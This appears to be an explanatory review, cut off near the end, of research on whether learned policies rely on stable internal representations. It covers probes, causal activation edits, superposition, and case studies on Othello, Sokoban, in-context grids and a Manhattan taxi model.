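# Robustness of learned policies that act on unstable internal representations

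## What policies and internal representations are, and what makes a representation unstable

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that turns what a system observes and remembers into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. Training produces a learned policy by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, over many trials or examples, until the network's actions score well. A learned policy can choose a chess program's moves, a robot arm's motions as it reaches for a cup, a sequence model's next turn on a taxi route through Manhattan, or a language model's next word or call to a software tool.

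The network turns an observation into an action by computing long lists of numbers, called activations. An internal representation is a pattern in these activations that carries information about the situation, such as that a cup is full or that the user writes in French. A representation is unstable when it is accurate in familiar conditions but weakens or changes when something irrelevant to the represented fact changes. For example, the pattern for "full" might shrink under a different kitchen lamp, causing a policy that acts on it to tip over a full cup. Researchers call any difference between training conditions and conditions of use a distribution shift.

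It helps to cut the policy in two. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an encoder, which maps a run of recent observations to a vector, and a policy network, which maps the vector to an action. Write o for the current observation, m for memory and h for the vector, or state. Then the encoder φ and the readout ψ give

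h = φ(o, m) and π(a | h) = ψ(h),

where π(a | h) is the probability of action a. Many networks have no such seam, since one training run shapes all the layers together. One can still pick a layer, call its activations h, and count everything before it as encoder and everything after it as readout.

When a self-driving car approaches a red traffic light, its observation is the current camera image. Its memory holds some information from the last few seconds, which matters if a lorry is now hiding the light. The readout assigns probabilities to braking, coasting and accelerating, and h should encode the fact that the light is red.

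### Accurate, used, stable, sufficient

To find out whether h carries "red", a researcher records h on many approaches, labels each vector "red" or "not red", and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the labelled vectors. A probe is usually linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), with W and b learned from the labels. The representation is accurate if the probe classifies approaches outside its training data correctly. A low score could mean that h doesn't carry "red" or that the probe is too crude to detect it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing networks, adds that probing alone cannot show whether the model depends on the information.

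The car may stop at red lights because the vehicle in front has its brake lights on. In that case, a probe can decode "red" from h even though the readout doesn't respond to it. A causal intervention can test this by editing h to encode "green", leaving the rest unchanged, and running the readout. If the probability of braking falls, the policy uses the representation. If a probe can decode the fact but its representation has no causal effect on the response, the representation is inert.

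In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network trained to count black shapes. They transplanted activations from its run on a picture with two shapes into its run on a picture with one. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the patches that contained shapes with more than 90% accuracy, but transplanting those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, yet transplanting a single patch changed the answer from one to two. A probe can therefore find a representation that does not affect the output and miss one that does. The network was a classifier, and Huang and Chang tested only 20 pairs of synthetic images, so their result proves only that these mismatches can occur. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models, where many of the features a probe weights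 most heavily help detect a behaviour but have little causal role in it.

Now suppose the car does use its "red" representation. The pattern is strong by day but drops to half its strength at dusk, although the light is just as red. The representation is accurate in familiar conditions, and the car uses it, but it is unstable. A representation is stable if the reading from h stays about the same under any change to the input that doesn't change the fact being represented.

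A reading stuck on "red" would pass that test, so we must also check that the reading changes when the fact does. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran this check on π0.5, a vision-language-action model (a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements). A linear probe recovered how much of the task remained with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. They then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same. They labelled progress on the new task as zero, but the probe's reading hardly changed. The probe had probably relied on the images rather than the instruction, which the R² of 0.95 did not reveal. A probe retrained on swapped instructions at a later layer did respond to the change, but its R² was only 0.33.

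Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried to steer the policy by editing the first layer's activations so that the probe there read more progress. Probes at later layers showed no change, and the robot's movements did not shift towards those of a later moment in the task. This does not prove that π0.5 makes no use of progress, because the edit followed a single direction at a single layer, and the policy may represent progress elsewhere or in another form.

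The last property is sufficiency, which means that h holds everything the action needs. Even if a car uses a representation of "red" that survives dusk, rain and glare, it cannot brake properly if h comes from a single image, because a single image contains no speed. A common remedy in video-game benchmarks, as Echchahed and Castro describe, is frame stacking, in which the encoder receives the last several frames together. If h lacks necessary information, further training cannot find the best policy. Too much information also slows learning, so designers want the encoder to drop the colour of buildings and keep the traffic lights. But training conditions determine what counts as irrelevant, so an encoder trained on dry roads may discard something the car will need on wet ones.

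Bad behaviour alone is not enough to tell which of these properties has failed, or whether the representation is at fault. *RoboIRS* (2026), a study of robot policies in unfamiliar scenes, starts from the suggestion that a policy may keep some of the internal computations it needs even when its behaviour becomes unreliable.

### Where shift enters

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Causal-Origin Taxonomy of Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. One step of a policy's life runs as follows: the world is in state s, the sensors produce an observation o, the policy picks an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. (The state s here is the true condition of the world, as against h, the policy's internal summary of it.) The probability of the whole step is a product:

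p(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

A shift is a change in one or more of the factors. Four of them concern the world, the sensors and the scoring:

- Initial states, p(s) at the start of a run. The car begins its drive in a city with unfamiliar junctions.
- Transitions, p(s′ | s, a). Rain has fallen, and the same pressure on the brake stops the car several metres later.
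- Rewards, p(r | s, a, s′). The operator begins to penalise hard braking.
- Observations, p(o | s). A mechanic remounts the camera at a new angle.

The remaining factor, π(a | o), is the policy itself, which can change while the world stays put, for instance because training continues.

Some of the boundaries between these kinds of shift are conventions. Wibowo and colleagues count lighting that stays fixed for the whole drive as part of the initial state, lighting that changes along the way as part of the transitions, and only changes to the camera as observation shift. All three give the encoder unfamiliar images, and any of them could weaken its representation of "red". The rain on the brakes, by contrast, leaves the image of the traffic light, and so its representation, mostly unchanged. The car overshoots because its world model (what it has learned about the states of its environment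 and how actions change them) fits dry roads. A better representation of red lights would not help here. Nor would it help if the reward changed, because that makes an old action worse without altering anything the frozen policy computes.

How much a policy's performance falls depends heavily on the kind of shift, so calling a policy robust means little unless the shift is named. In published benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues rearranged by factor, a policy for a simulated running animal scored 5,751 undisturbed, 901 with random noise on its observations and 3,790 with noise of the same nominal size on its actions. They warn that equal noise settings need not be equally severe, so a comparison within a single factor may be more informative. In a driving simulator, one training method scored about 90 in its training conditions (estimated from a published learning curve), 98 under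 mild changes of weather and 3.3 on new road layouts, though the taxonomy classes both changes as shifts in initial states. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 robust training algorithms over 273 perturbation settings and found that the shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

### Overlapping features and the margin between them

Even a representation of something as simple as a red light can be fragile, and one possible cause is crowding. Networks often represent a property, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and the amount of activation along that direction gives the feature's strength. A space of 500 dimensions has only 500 directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more features than that must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition*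 (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, which represented five features in a plane as the corners of a pentagon.

The price is interference. For directions v of length one and strengths a, the readout of feature j, as Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it, is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

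The first term is the feature's own strength. Every other active feature adds interference in proportion to the cosine of the angle between its direction and this feature's direction. Usually few features are active at once, so the interference stays manageable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a nonlinear decoder can also suppress small interference, though it shrinks the genuine values as well.

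Crowding is common. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) using a state with 4,096 dimensions, so its readout directions must overlap. Crowding can also arise in a network with plenty of dimensions, because training may leave it with a low feature rank, meaning that its activations use few independent directions. Superposition is only one route to instability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is enough to make a network vulnerable to small adversarial changes to its input, but not that it causes every such vulnerability.

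As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the car's h contains a direction for "red traffic light" and a neighbouring one for "red shop sign", with a cosine of 0.6 between them. (Neighbours among seven evenly spaced directions in a plane have a cosine of about 0.62.) The light is red with signal strength s, and there is no sign. The readout for the light is then s, while leakage alone gives the sign a readout of 0.6s, which is 0.4s lower. Suppose the difference between the two readouts also contains normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The sign then has the higher readout whenever the noise against the light exceeds 0.4s.

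In daylight (s = 1), the lead is 0.4, or four standard deviations, and the wrong feature wins in about 0.003% of steps. At dusk the signal halves (s = 0.5), the lead falls to two standard deviations, and the wrong feature wins in about 2.3% of steps, roughly 700 times as often.

A second car, with a daylight signal of 2, would most likely score 100% over a thousand daylight steps, as would the first. At dusk, with both signals halved, the second car errs in 0.003% of steps and the first in 2.3%. High accuracy in familiar conditions is therefore little guide to the margin, because accuracy gets close to 100% well before a larger margin stops being useful. A high score can also hide a worse problem than a thin margin, which is reliance on a shortcut. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) describes a shortcut policy that earned high returns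 while one hidden situation was much more common than its alternative, and did much worse when the odds reversed.

### Small error rates over many steps

A slip rate of 2.3% per step at dusk matters because a policy acts repeatedly. If steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. Over 50 steps, which for a car may be a few seconds, the chance of at least one slip is about 0.16% in daylight and about 68% at dusk. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps at which the chance of a run without slips falls to a half, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p). For the car, that is about 22,000 steps in daylight and 30 at dusk.

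The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, that steps are independent and that nothing corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a task simple enough to check this, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a supplied list. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the run went on. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further, including in larger models. Recent models that reason in writing before they answer were not affected by earlier mistakes.

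Early errors tend to persist in longer and messier tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems built from several cooperating language models, using another language model to annotate them. The median fault was introduced 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study examined transcripts, not activations, so it does not show that an internal representation was unstable. It is evidence against treating the steps of a run as independent.

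If the dusk noise kept the same value for all 50 steps, the car's chance of slipping at all would fall from 68% back to 2.3%, but a car that did slip would misread the light all the way through the junction. When the noise is independent at each step, the next step usually corrects a slip, and the car can often brake a tenth of a second late without harm.

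## How to test whether a policy uses what it represents

To test whether the car at the junction acts on its "red" pattern, a researcher can combine a probe with a causal intervention. Both need controls, because a probe can score well for the wrong reason and almost any large edit will disturb a network.

### Reading the fact

The first step is to collect activations with known labels. An annotator can label the colour of a light straight away, but can apply a label such as "the car will turn left here" only after the car has turned. Each drive should go entirely into either the training data or the test data, because a probe tested on frames from a drive it was trained on may succeed by recognising the drive.

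Accuracy is misleading when a label is rare. If the light is red in 5% of frames, a probe that always predicts "not red" is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, which is high only if the probe detects most of the true cases and most of its positive predictions are correct.

A probe can score well on held-out data by learning a shortcut. If one junction's light is red in nearly every recording, the probe could learn what that junction looks like and ignore the light. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an equivalent example for text, where a probe may learn that "walk" takes the label "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed checking for this by training a second probe of the same design on random labels, with each word in the vocabulary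 keeping the same label wherever it occurs. The second probe's score estimates how much the design can memorise, and subtracting it from the original probe's score gives its selectivity.

For the car, each junction would get a random label. A probe that scores 97% on the true colour and 55% on the random labels has a selectivity of 42 points. Another that scores 98% and 90% has a selectivity of 8, so it is weaker evidence despite its higher accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe read the fact or exploited something else. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

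*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control's fixed random labels may only require trivial memorization, unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that activations cannot contain the information needed to predict the random labels. It reports a probe that scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

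It may be better to design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the car, one could shuffle labels among frames taken at the same distance from the junction. Training the same probe on an untrained network, or on the raw camera image, also shows how much of the score comes from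 the policy's training.

### Editing the fact

A linear probe for several states has one vector of weights for each. Call two of them w_red and w_green, and let d = w_green − w_red. Green's lead over red in the probe's reading is then d · h plus a constant. To change the reading from red to green, the researcher subtracts the old state's direction and adds the new one's:

h′ = h + c(w_green − w_red).

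This edit raises green's lead by c‖d‖². If red leads by 4 and d has length 2, then c = 2 gives green a lead of 4, and the edit has length 4.

If the probability of braking falls after the edit, the cause could still be general damage. The control is an edit of the same length in a random direction, which disturbs the activations by the same distance but typically changes the probe's "red" reading much less. In a space of 400 dimensions, a random edit of length 4 typically moves the reading by about 0.4, whereas the targeted edit moves it by 8. If braking falls equally after both edits, there is no evidence that the policy uses "red". The comparison should include several random directions, since one may happen to affect braking. The evidence is stronger if the targeted edit makes the car do what it normally does at a green light, rather than just fail to brake.

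### Othello: the wrong probe and the unused board

Othello, a game in which players trap and flip each other's black and white discs, allows such a precise prediction because the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to continue lists of moves with legal ones, without ever showing it a board. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20%, not far below the rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe cut the error to 1.7% on the trained network, but did little better than the linear probe on the untrained one.

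Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been given the wrong labels. When they relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for "black" and "white". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's, so the network's representation of it reverses after every move even if the disc stays black. Someone probing for "black" would have seen the representation flip for no apparent reason, although the network stably represented whether the disc belonged to the player to move.

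Both teams then edited the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues edited every layer from a chosen one onwards, warning that changing a single layer was unlikely to work because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves. (The failed attempt to steer π0.5 through its first layer may have had the same problem.) Nanda and colleagues added the new state's direction at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and found 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. They did not compare the edit with a random one, but random damage would hardly produce the correct set of moves for a different board.

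The same representation can have no effect on a smaller network's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes versions trained with fewer layers. Probes read the board from a one-layer network about as well as from the first layer of the eight-layer one. Editing that board produced the matching moves in a four-layer network but not in the one-layer network.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the policy needs the representation. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler clues are enough once few squares remain empty. Editing the board representation in late games still worked, with 0.11 errors per position. The network may have two ways to compute the same answer, and the edit shows only that one of them can change the output.

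### Sokoban: readable moves and effective edits

The Othello networks are trained only to predict legal moves, not to win. Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets on a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network (one that carries activations over from step to step) by rewarding it for solving levels with four boxes. The network has three recurrent layers and runs each of them three times per move. Each square of the grid has its own activations, so researchers can probe one square at a time.

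They wanted to know whether the network represents a plan, meaning a sequence of future actions. Their probes predicted, for example, which way a box would next move off a given square, with labels taken from later in the episode. They trained and tested the probes on hard levels that a greedy player cannot solve, and excluded the first five steps, when the plan was still forming.

For the edit, they raised the probe's score for the desired direction to a level α. With p as that direction's weight vector,

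h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖².

This is the smallest change that raises the score to α, and it does nothing if the score has already reached α. They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. They tried several values of α for each probe, measured how often the network's action changed as intended, and reported the best result.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect of edits | Best-case effect |
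|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box next leaves a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player next leaves a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only the box-direction probe had a strong causal effect. The next-box probe predicted slightly better than the player-direction probe, but edits based on it worked slightly less often, so predictive accuracy was a poor guide to a probe's causal effect. The network tended not to follow edits that would have left a box stuck, so for the best-case column Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a deadlock.

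These results have no random-edit baseline, which matters most for the best-case figures. If an edit only randomized the next push among four open, equally likely directions, it would produce a specified direction 25% of the time, and at least once in three tries 58% of the time. The low figures are also hard to interpret, because the edits changed only the square that the box, target or player currently occupied, so the activations at other squares could still contain the old plan. When the edits stopped, the network usually went back to a better route.

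The same study shows that a representation can still work on boards that the network's original final layers cannot accept. Those layers take only ten-by-ten grids, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced them with probes for the next action and pooled the probes' outputs over the whole board. With its recurrent layers unchanged, this version solved 64 of 484 levels larger than ten squares in both dimensions and 221 of 486 levels within the original size. The lower rate on large boards could come from a weaker representation or from harder puzzles.

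### Sokoban: steering a whole route

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such predictions form a plan that guides an entire episode. They trained their own network of the same type and probed each square for the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it, with "never" as a possible value for both. A probe for one square had only 160 weights and far outperformed a probe given the raw board, so the probes themselves were probably not solving the puzzles.

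When drawn on the board, the decoded directions tended to form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues then made the network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the probes predicted the network's later actions more accurately. In another set of levels, an obvious first push blocked a corridor that the player needed to enter. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, but three when it was 14 squares long. This is what one would expect if the plan grows across the board during the extra rounds.

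To test whether the plan steers behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the player, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. Without edits, the network took the short path. At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short path. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction of travel at the start of the long path, until the player or box had moved that way. An edit succeeded only if the network solved the level by the long path. For comparison, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

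Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Edits to the box's route succeeded in 56%, 73% and 81% of levels at the first, second and third layers, compared with 31%, 31% and 4% for random vectors. The box edit's advantage at the first layer was therefore only about 25 points. Random vectors may succeed this often because disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to divert the player. Their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for the player's path.

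Edits to the player's path worked more than 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues, but only 7% of the time in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues. Bush and colleagues used purpose-built levels with two workable routes and edited the entire short one, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares in hard levels. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits, success fell much further for the player's path than for the box's route. The player's path may therefore depend more on which squares the plan excludes than on the direction at any one square. If so, the 7% reflects edits that changed too little of the plan, and doesn't show that the representation has no effect on behavior. This remains a guess because the two groups trained separate networks.

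The choice of layer matters too. Bush and colleagues also tried to make the network solve levels with a blocked corridor, which it never solved unaided. Editing the box's direction at the second layer worked no better than a random edit. At the third layer, the box edits worked much better than edits to the player's path. A researcher who tested only the second layer might have concluded that the network did not use the box's direction.

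An edit's strength can also make the test misleading. Weak edits changed little, and very strong ones succeeded less often than moderate ones. Editing more squares helped at low strength but hurt at high strength, which Bush and colleagues attribute to activations leaving the range they occupy in normal play. Outside that range, an edit might fail even though the policy uses the represented fact, or succeed by triggering a response that ordinary activations never trigger. One can check whether the edited activations have larger norms or higher probe scores than any natural ones. Transplanting activations from a real run, as Huang and Chang did with their shape-counting network, ensures that each transplanted activation occurs naturally, though its combination with the others may not.

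Bush and colleagues made all 400 steering levels by rotating and reflecting 50 designs. The success rates show that the plan can steer the network, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. An outdated plan can also have influence. In five published examples, a wall disappeared during the episode and opened a shorter route. The decoded plan did not change in two of them. Five chosen examples cannot give a failure rate, but they show that the plan can fail to update when the board changes.

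### Grids that language models learn but fail to use

A representation may also be useful for one task and inert for another. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a context if it isn't inert there, and flexibly deployable if it also works in contexts other than the one that produced it.

The graph-tracing task places 16 or 25 unrelated words on a square grid. A random walk moves from word to neighbouring word, and the model receives only the resulting list. It must then give the next word, and any neighbour of the last one counts as correct. The study also arranged words along a line, using a list of neighbouring pairs instead of a walk. The study tested four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters.

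To see whether the activations mirrored the layout, Lepori and colleagues averaged each word's activations over a stretch of the list and computed two measures. The first, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Dividing by the same sum over all pairs gives

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low value means that neighbours lie close together. The second, distance correlation, compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of grid steps between them, across all pairs.

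If three words, A, B and C, are in that order on a line and their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 along one direction, the energy is (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 4) = 1/3 and the correlation is 1. If the activations of B and C swap places, the energy rises to 5/6 and the correlation falls to −0.5. In the language models, energy generally fell and correlation rose as the list grew longer, though in some cases the geometry formed early and then degraded.

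Lepori and colleagues then changed where the walk appeared. When it formed the start of the model's own reply, so that the next word followed directly, the models reliably named a valid neighbour. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The geometry was about as good in the second condition, if anything slightly better, so poorer learning of the layout does not explain the gap, and longer walks did not close it.

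Their second task, adaptive world modelling, requires more than continuing the walk. After the list, the model sees examples that pair each word with another according to a hidden rule, such as "go two squares down", and must then apply the rule to a new word. The open models did poorly. Their best results were around 40%, on the four-by-four grid, where naming a random neighbour from the walk would score 33% for the rule "go one square down".

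Failure to learn the rule cannot fully explain the models' poor results. As a control, Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt and gave the same kind of examples. Scores were usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid.

Lepori and colleagues also measured the geometry of the same words when they reappeared in the examples, and found that it matched the grid less well than it had during the walk, although the layout had not changed. "Inert" may therefore cover two faults. The model might fail to carry the layout over to the examples, or it might carry it over and not use it. The researchers inferred disuse from answers and geometry and did not edit activations. One could try to distinguish the two faults by copying a word's activations from the walk into the examples. If accuracy rose, it would be more likely that the model had failed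 to carry the layout over.

Models that reason in writing before answering might avoid the problem by working out the layout in words. Lepori and colleagues tested four frontier models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored at or near 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, which was enough to pass the lenient grading. Telling the models the size of the grid improved their accuracy on the main task, but not to 100%. Newer models may do better. The researchers had no access to these four models' activations, so the errors could come either from failing to form a usable layout or from failing to use one.

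## The Manhattan taxi model: an accurate map that is not used reliably

A much smaller network, which gives directions around Manhattan, can be inspected more closely. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained it in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) and concluded from its routes that it was very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined its activations in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) and found an accurate map.

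### Learning a city from lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, E", and a marker for the end of the ride. The network learns to predict each item from the ones before it, without access to the map or any coordinates.

The researchers trained separate transformers on three kinds of route. The first kind was the shortest path between the pick-up and drop-off points of a real taxi ride. For the second, noisier kind, they added random delays to the streets before computing the shortest paths. The third kind was a random walk, in which the taxi chooses each turn at random.

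All three networks looked competent. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between unfamiliar pairs of places were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

However, a network can do well on legal next turns while having learned very little. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this using a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

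### Two routes to one intersection

Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same intersection, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. The same continuations are legal for both. If a network allows "north, north, west" after one route but not after the other, it is treating the same situation as two different ones.

The compression test checks for this mistake. For two routes of equal length to the same intersection, it samples 30 continuations from the network after one of them. The pair passes only if the network also assigns every turn in all 30 continuations a probability above 1% after the other route.

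The distinction test looks for the opposite mistake, treating two situations as one. Suppose a taxi can turn north from either of two intersections, A and B, but can then turn east only if it started from A. The next turn alone cannot tell A from B, but "north, east" can. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest sequences that are legal from A but not from B the boundary between them, and compute two scores:

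- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts from A and rejects from B.
- Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that really is legal from A and illegal from B.

| Training routes | Accuracy of position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
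| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always told different situations apart, but it often failed to recognise that two routes had led to the same one. The table gives it a compression score of 0.68, but other runs in the same study scored 0.46, at the same 1% threshold, and about 0.50. Beckmann and colleagues later got 0.524 with the original code. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between 0.46 and 0.68, so the safest estimate is that the network failed on between a third and just over half of the pairs.

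The scores also depend on the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues lowered it from 1% to one in a million, the random-walk network's compression rose to 0.99, but its distinction recall fell to 0.11. At that threshold the network accepts almost any continuation, so it rarely accepts one after one route and rejects it after another.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's rides. They followed 6,400 generated rides on the real map and, where a turn was illegal, added a new street that let the ride continue for as long as possible. The random-walk network's map had streets labeled "north-west" that ran east, and others that needed flyovers.

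They then considered whether a network with the right map might have produced these streets through a few random errors. They took valid rides, changed the label of one turn in some of them to match the network's error rate, and drew a map from the results. This map was much closer to the real one than the network's was, which they took as evidence that the network's underlying map was incoherent.

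In a more practical test, the researchers replaced some of each network's chosen turns with other legal ones. In an adversarial detour, the replacement is the legal turn that the network ranks lowest. When they replaced 75% of turns this way, the random-walk network still produced valid routes in 66% of cases, but the shortest-path networks produced none.

Even rare detours caused the network trained on shortest paths to produce many invalid routes. With 1% of turns forced, 63% to 67% of its routes were valid, depending on the kind of detour. The routes in its training set average about 38 turns, so at that rate about a third of rides would contain a detour. About a third of rides failed, so a single unexpected turn was probably enough to make most routes invalid.

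### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann and colleagues analysed the random-walk network, which has 48 layers with 1,600 dimensions each. They averaged its activations over many visits to each intersection v and subtracted the overall average:

uᵥ = cᵥ − c̄.

Here cᵥ is the average activation for the intersection, c̄ is the overall average, and uᵥ is the intersection's direction. The taxi's position was read as the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct 99.7% of the time on new rides, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. For 99.6% of intersections, it was correct on at least 90% of visits.

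To test whether the network uses this position, they "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the same destination but in different directions. The taxi drove to X, and they edited the activations at layer 11:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

If the network acts on the position, its top prediction after the edit should be the move that leads from T to the destination. This happened in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% when the edit used random intersections. Teleportation worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the 4,202 intersections that could be tested.

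To test whether the network's map also includes streets, Beckmann and colleagues passed each intersection's average activations through the network's own output layer. This gave exactly the right set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. That set shows which exits an intersection has but not where they lead, so the researchers ran two further tests.

In the steering test, the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into the activations, fed in a move, and measured which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first among 4,516 candidates for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained a separate linear probe for each compass direction to predict where that move would lead. For intersections left out of training, the probes predicted the correct destination 89.2% of the time, compared with 0.03% for probes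 trained on shuffled targets.

The steering test is less dependable than you would expect from its high scores. While a smaller network was training, the steering test's top-five score fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, even though probing accuracy rose from 72.4% to 82.6% and navigation improved. Beckmann and colleagues therefore prefer the probing test, and suggest that steering may become less effective because it gives the network only one past position. Their explanation is plausible, but preferring the probing test means that the comparison of streets between networks relies mainly on reading the networks' representations rather than editing them.

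### Tracking position and direction

At each step, the network updates the positions it stored at recent steps, which Beckmann and colleagues call its look-back window, rather than working out its position from the whole list of turns. When they erased the position information from all past steps on rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of the position reading fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the latest past position brought it back to 60.0%, and keeping the last six, to 91.7%. Erasing the same number of random directions instead made no difference.

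A separate pattern in the activations, their angle in a plane within the 1,600 dimensions, gives the destination's bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set this angle themselves, the taxi followed the new direction over the next 12 moves with a median error of the same size.

Removing the compass showed that it is largely separate from what the model learned about legal turns. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of individual moves stayed legal. Removing a random plane instead left the success rate at 94%.

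### How a legal ride turns illegal

Beckmann and colleagues generated rides between the kinds of origin and destination that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw the map. The two points were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in rides like those used for training. The position reading was still 99% accurate, but 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn.

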